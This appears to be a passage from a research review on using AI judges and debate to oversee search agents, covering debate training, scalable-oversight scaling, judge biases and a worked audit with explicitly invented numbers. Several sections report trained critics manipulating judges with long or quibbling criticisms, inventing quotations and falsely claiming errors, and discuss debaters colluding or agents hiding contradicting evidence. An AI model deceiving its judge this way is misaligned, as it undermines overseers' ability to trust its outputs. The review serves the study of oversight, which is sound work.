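With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The two-point gain over the judge alone is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

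Debate didn't work without restrictions. When critics could write as much as they liked, they soon won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors in full. The researchers think players trained through debate will normally learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with the limits, critics learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Some had instructions to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because only attacks earned a reward.

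The result for rebuttals differs from Elasky and colleagues'. With the normal judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, it lost accuracy faster during training, but a reply from the solver offset most of this effect. A judge that can't check a criticism itself may need the other side to answer it.

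Critics that had learned to win invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed them. Software that checks quotations, like Khan and colleagues', could catch the invented ones, though nobody tried this here.

Training useful critics is also difficult. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore identify a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

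### How large a gap can debate bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as models become more capable. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and gave each model separate ratings as a debater and as a judge. On three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. This result is encouraging, but it is partly due to the set-up, because stronger debaters also faced stronger opponents. On the fourth set, neither rating changed much with capability.

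Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. In the estimate, the weaker model can work in stages, first overseeing a slightly stronger model that then helps to oversee the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for oversight by debate, compared with 9% to 14% for three other tests, such as finding malicious code hidden in a program. The rate was lower for more capable systems with the same gap. The estimate also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

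The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge doesn't by itself reliably predict whether debate will help. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen model could solve 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and the larger gpt-oss model 8.7 points more. Debate clearly helped the Qwen judge but didn't help the gpt-oss judge. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that debate helps least when the judge is very weak or as strong as the debaters, but even between those extremes the gains were small. A developer will probably learn more by testing the intended critic and judge than by comparing their general ability.

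### What carries over to agents that search

A judge that can't read two long trajectories in full is in a similar position to the judge in Khan and colleagues' study, who couldn't see the story. Their results suggest letting each agent quote from its observations, with software to check that the quotations match the record. This is simple to do because the record contains everything the agent's tools returned. The check can confirm that a page contained the quoted words, but not that the page was right.

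If the judge can read both trajectories, Elasky and colleagues' conditions are the better guide. A developer could test them on questions with known answers. First, the critic and the judge would separately label the same answers as right or wrong, to see whether the critic is more accurate. Then the judge would read the criticisms, and the developer would check whether the judge opened the observations they mention or only repeated the critic's claims. Its own search tools might give the critic the advantage it needs, but none of these experiments tried this.

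Criticism may be less decisive in research than in programming. If a critic claims that an input will break a program, the judge can run the program on that input. In the lighthouse example, a critic could point out that Agent A never looked for Ida Brekke's birthplace. That is a fair objection to "Norway", but it doesn't show that Norway is wrong. The sentence about Gothenburg does show that, and an agent that has found it can easily refute a false claim about Brekke's birthplace. If neither agent has found it, the false claim is easy to defend. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore depends partly on how well the agents have searched.

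Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help with research ideas and experimental designs, where a critic might notice a hidden assumption or a confounding factor. But they tested only tasks that can be checked automatically, and the 2026 training experiment used only math problems with known answers.

We also learn little from these studies about agents that deliberately hide evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters' training encouraged honesty, and that debate may not work with deceptive models. In the training experiment, some solvers were told to give wrong answers, but they learned to ignore this instruction because correct solutions were rewarded more. The researchers call this a mild test. A search agent could mislead a judge without saying anything false, by never opening the page that contradicts its answer.

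## What besides the evidence sways the verdict, and how can a judge be tested and improved?

A verdict can also depend on the order of the answers, their length, confident wording, the judge's prior belief and its preference for text from similar models. In a recent test of eight judges, an average of 31% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. A tester can measure each influence by changing one feature, keeping the evidence the same and counting how many verdicts change. The best-supported remedies are to make the judge check each step against the observations and to distrust any verdict that depends on the order of the answers.

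### The order of the answers

A judge that weighs only the evidence picks the same answer whichever one it reads first, so it can be tested by having it judge every pair twice, once in each order. *LLMAdBench* (2026) ran this test on eight judges, which compared chatbot answers containing advertising on six criteria. All eight were sensitive to order, and even the most stable one had an error rate of 24.4%. Some of these errors may not be due to order, since a judge can also change its verdict when it reads the same pair twice in the same order. Repeating the original order would help separate this inconsistency from the effect of order.

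The direction of the order effect also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had judges compare summaries, the same model leaned towards the second. Its choice changed when the order was swapped in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those it picked whichever summary came second both times. On the same material, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 unstable comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908. In nearly all of these, the judge favoured the second summary or showed no clear pattern. A developer therefore can't look up a model's order effect and subtract it. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in Wu and Cardie's main tests, so anyone repeating those should present each pair in both orders.

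Average accuracy can hide how often a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. KC made test pairs by taking a good answer and worsening a copy of it, for example by cutting the last sentences or changing the numbers, so the tester knew in advance which answer was better. In English, the judge, a small 2024 model called Qwen2.5-7B, chose the better answer 85% of the time when that answer came first and 78% when it came second. Although these rates differ by only seven points, swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 of 100 pairs. The judge chose the first answer both times on 22 pairs and the second both times on 15, so most of the effect cancelled out in the average.

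According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order in which the two answers appear affects the verdict most when they are close in quality. For research agents, those are the disagreements in which both sides have a plausible case.

### Length and confident wording

KC tested whether the judge prefers longer answers by adding repeated sentences to a copy of a good answer, which made the copy slightly worse. The judge preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of verdicts in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from only 40 verdicts, so the judge was wrong three times in English and ten times in Hindi. The test covers only repetition, which is easy to spot. A judge might more often prefer an answer padded with relevant but unnecessary facts.

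Length is sometimes relevant, because a longer research report may cover more of the question or contain the one sentence that settles it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting all answers to the same length first. Cutting is risky for research because it could remove a decisive sentence, such as the one about Gothenburg in the lighthouse example. Instructions can also create a length preference. Wu and Cardie told their judge to prefer the shorter of two equally valid answers because of their scoring method, but this would be a poor rule for judging reports.

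Confidence is harder to classify as a bias, because it can be good evidence. When only one of two agents had the right answer on BrowseComp, choosing the more confident agent was correct roughly nine times out of ten. But confidence can mislead judges when it doesn't track success. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two web agents succeeded about equally often, but judges overestimated the success rate of the one with the more confident reports by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) found that small open models sometimes chose a forceful false answer over a neutral true one. In a study of 369 human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that slanted rhetoric also moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

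A developer can test whether stated confidence sways the judge by changing only the confidence an agent states, while keeping its answer and observations fixed. If the agents' confidence predicts their accuracy on questions with known answers, the judge should give it some weight, but no more than its predictive value on those questions justifies.

Another option is to ignore an agent's stated confidence and use the probabilities it assigned to its own words as it wrote them. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested this on debates about how to grade essays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probabilities distinguished seriously flawed arguments from others with a score of 0.80 for the agent that argued for a grade and 0.63 for its critic. But another language model decided which arguments were flawed, so the figures measure agreement with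 that model and may not carry over to judging whether an answer is true.

### Prior belief

A judge usually has a prior belief about the answer before it reads anything. That helps when the belief is right, and the judge should give it some weight. It causes errors when an agent has found a source that settles the question and the judge still favors its prior belief. You et al. argue that a judge that can't look things up has to fall back on its prior beliefs whenever the agents' material lacks a key fact, and may then mark down a valid but unfamiliar approach.

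The size of the effect seems to depend on the model. For example, in the study that assigned each judge a starting view, the debates helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much more than GPT-5.2.

A tester can ask the judge the question without showing it the agents' answers, instead of assigning it a view. The tester then sorts the pairs by whether the judge's own answer matches the right agent, the wrong agent or neither. If the judge picks the right agent far more often in the first group than in the second, memory is probably influencing its verdicts. Some of the gap could come from difficulty, since questions the judge gets wrong often have misleading evidence. Questions about invented people, like those Metales and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

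The wording of the question can also steer a model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a test with maths problems that ask for a comparison. Rewording a question into a logically equivalent one that contained "more" or "less" systematically pulled the models' answers towards that word. A judge could therefore answer differently when asked "Is Agent B's answer more accurate?" than when asked which answer the evidence favours.

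### Preference for its own output

Models can also favour text that they or similar models wrote. Futurism's *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias* describes a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B chose between products, films or scientific papers after reading one description by a person and one by a model. All three consistently chose the items that a model had described, and GPT-4 favoured its own text most. Thirteen people who took the same test only slightly preferred the models' descriptions, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. These models are now very old, and the choices had no correct answer.

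When both research agents are copies of the judge's model, as in Wu and Cardie's system, this preference can't favour one agent over the other, but it could still make the judge too willing to accept an error that both agents make. When the agents are different models and one of them is also the judge, the preference unfairly favours that agent.

A judge may side with its own model more often because that model is right more often, so the rate alone doesn't show favoritism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge picks the right answer in 90% of cases when only its own model is right and 70% when only the other model is right. An unrelated third model, judging the same pairs, gets 88% and 76%. The judge's gap is 20 points, while the third model's is 12, perhaps because one agent explains its answers more clearly. The eight-point difference is the best estimate of how much the judge favors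 its own model.

### Does the judge detect faults or just flag a lot of runs?

A judge can also appear to catch errors that it has no way of seeing. Mohammadi demonstrated this with his simulated customer-support desk, where he made each faulty run by changing one thing in a correct run. This gives every faulty run a clean counterpart, and he subtracts one flag rate from the other:

> paired discrimination = share of faulty runs that the judge flags − share of their clean counterparts that it flags

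A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply could not distinguish faulty runs from their clean counterparts when the fault had left the reply unchanged. It read the same text for both and gave the same verdict, so its paired discrimination was zero, even though it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault.

The apparent detection rate reflected which kinds of reply the judge tended to flag, even when they were correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct refusals made because the refund window had closed, the item wasn't refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that Mohammadi could insert only in refunds therefore seemed easy to detect. When he ran the same judge on newer software, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and the paired discrimination was still zero.

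A smaller model had the same problem to an extreme degree. When told to check every step, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones.

When the larger model checked each step of the full record, its paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged was 1, the maximum. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its true false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, a judge with the same overall detection rate would catch about 43 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag about 34 correct runs, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

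The step-checking judge had two other weaknesses that matter for research:

- It rarely checked the final reply against the record. Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, and the judge caught nine. In one case the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.
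- It did worse on faults that arose naturally. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 cases, and automatic rules found a fault in 13. The judge flagged six of those 13, along with four of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. The seven it missed had all stopped early and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

A research judge could make the first mistake by confirming that every search was sensible and then accepting an answer that none of the search results supported. The second suggests that planted faults are useful for comparing judges but overstate how well a judge will perform on real trajectories.

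### What do the remedies cost, and do they work?

Of the ways to improve a judge, checking each claim against the observations has the strongest evidence. It enabled a judge that could not tell faulty runs from sound ones to do so perfectly when the record revealed the fault. The check took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. Mohammadi's judge had a written procedure to check against, which research lacks. It also failed to check replies, which suggests that the instructions should include a separate line about checking the final answer.

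Running the same check three times and taking a majority vote raised the time to 30.2 seconds and brought no measurable gain. With voting, the judge missed 42 of the invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three attempts missed the promise. Repetition can remove random errors, but the judge made most of these errors every time.

**Hiding the agents' reasoning** stops the judge from relying on what an agent claims in its thoughts. Lee and colleagues tested how much useful information this throws away by letting AggAgent read only the observations and final answers. Its average scores across six benchmarks changed as follows:

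| Model | Full trajectories | Reasoning hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47.9 | 45.1 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.8 | 54.6 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | −0.03 |

Even with the agents' reasoning hidden, AggAgent outscored every other method that Lee and colleagues tested. Hiding the reasoning adds no running cost and reduces accuracy only slightly, especially with a strong judge. But these agents weren't trying to mislead anyone, so the test doesn't measure how well hiding the reasoning protects a judge from being misled. The protection is also incomplete, because an agent can make the same claims in the explanation that usually comes with its final answer.

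**Giving the judge its own search tools** is the only one of these remedies that can supply a fact neither agent retrieved. On three benchmarks, You et al. compared five judges that actively check their material and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly reward agreement with people's preferences, so they are a poor test of whether a judge can find missing evidence. The case for search tools therefore rests mainly on the argument that a judge can't correct a shared error from records that lack the answer. Each search also takes money and time. AggAgent avoids both because its tools only read finished trajectories. It adds 5.7% to the cost of running eight agents, compared with 3.7% for a judge that reads only the final answers and 41% for one that first summarises every trajectory.

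**Judging again with the order swapped** doubles the cost of judging. For AggAgent with eight agents, the doubled cost would still be only about 11% of the cost of the searches, though the share would be larger with two agents. Removing the order effect doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related bias, in which judges that score a text from 1 to 5 favour certain positions in the list of possible scores. Placing each score equally often in every position removes this bias by design. Compared with asking the same number of times in a fixed order, this detectably improved agreement with human scores in only eight of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. It never detectably reduced agreement. Developers can also train a judge for consistency by rewarding it for giving the correct verdict in both orders.

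**Letting the judge abstain** is possible once it has seen each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording a tie when the two verdicts conflict. If exactly one answer is right, a tie means that the judge failed to identify it. KC's results can be used to calculate how much this rule would help. When the verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is right, so each of those pairs counts as half right on average. In English, the verdict changed for 37 pairs, which accounts for 18.5 points of the judge's 81.5% accuracy. The other 63 points must come from the 63 pairs with a stable verdict, so the judge was right on all of them. The table repeats this calculation for each language, assuming that the judge never declared a tie itself.

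| Language | Accuracy over both orders | Pairs with the same verdict in both orders | Right when the verdicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63 of 100 | 63 of 63 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67 of 100 | 67 of 67 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64 of 100 | 59 of 64 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48 of 100 | 40 of 48 |

Across the four languages, the judge was right on 77% of pairs when it had to answer every one. When it abstained on unstable pairs, it was right on 95% of those it decided but left about 40% undecided. Deciding those by coin flip would bring overall accuracy back to 77%, so swapping helps only if the undecided pairs are settled by a better method, such as another search or human review. The pairs were also easier than most research disagreements, since one answer was a damaged copy of the other. Wu and Cardie's judge couldn't have used this rule, because its instructions forbade a blank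 answer.

### A worked audit

A developer could combine these tests in an audit like the following, whose results are all invented. The audit begins with 200 questions on which two agents disagreed and exactly one was right. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 400 verdicts.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 132 |
| Wrong both times | 18 |
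| First answer both times | 38 |
| Second answer both times | 12 |

When the right answer comes first, the judge is right on 132 + 38 = 170 pairs, or 85%. When it comes second, the judge is right on 132 + 12 = 144, or 72%. A developer who tested only the first arrangement would overrate the judge. The fair figure is the average, 78.5%.

The developer then compares the judge with a simpler rule, which discards blanks and takes the more confident agent's answer. Suppose this rule is right on 146 pairs, or 73%. The judge beats it by only 5.5 points, though it beats a coin flip by 28.5. If the judge abstains whenever the order of the answers changes its verdict, it decides 150 pairs and gets 132 of them right, which is 88%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 92%. Whether that is good enough depends on how the other 50 pairs are handled.

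The developer next uses a set for shared errors, borrowing Mohammadi's idea of a clean counterpart. For each of 100 questions, repeated attempts supply one pair of agents that agreed on the same wrong answer and another pair that agreed on the right one. The judge overrules the agents in 20 of the wrong pairs and 12 of the right pairs, so its paired discrimination is only eight points. It replaces six of the 20 overruled wrong answers with the right one.

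Such a judge would lower accuracy in practice. On FEVER, when Wu and Cardie's agents agreed on an answer, they were right about 76% of the time. Out of 1,000 agreed answers at that accuracy, the judge would make about 91 of the 760 right ones wrong and correct about 14 of the 240 wrong ones. It would be better to leave agreed answers alone, or to run another search when the judge rejects one instead of changing it.

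The last set tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The developer selects 100 of the 132 pairs that the judge got right both times, all with a single observation that settles the question. In the lighthouse example, that observation is the sentence about Gothenburg in Agent B's trajectory. The developer then edits the correct agent's trajectory in three ways and reruns the judge, this time allowing it to abstain.

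| Removed from the right agent's trajectory | Judge still picks that agent's answer |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant observation of similar length | 96 of 100 |
| The decisive observation, but not the agent's own mentions of it | 81 of 100 |
| The decisive observation and every mention of it | 42 of 100 |

This set can't be scored against an answer key, because Sweden is still the correct answer without the sentence about Gothenburg, but the remaining evidence favours Norway. A judge that follows the evidence should therefore switch or abstain. The first row shows how often the verdict changes when an edit removes nothing important, and the other rows should be read by how far they fall below it.

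Removing the decisive observation alone changes only 15 more verdicts than the irrelevant edit did. Also removing the agent's mentions of it changes another 39, so in those cases the mentions were enough to convince the judge without the observation. That would be a reason to hide the agents' reasoning, or to require the judge to name the observation behind each claim it accepts. The other 42 verdicts stay the same even with both removed. Asking the judge those 42 questions without showing it the agents' answers would reveal how many it already knew.
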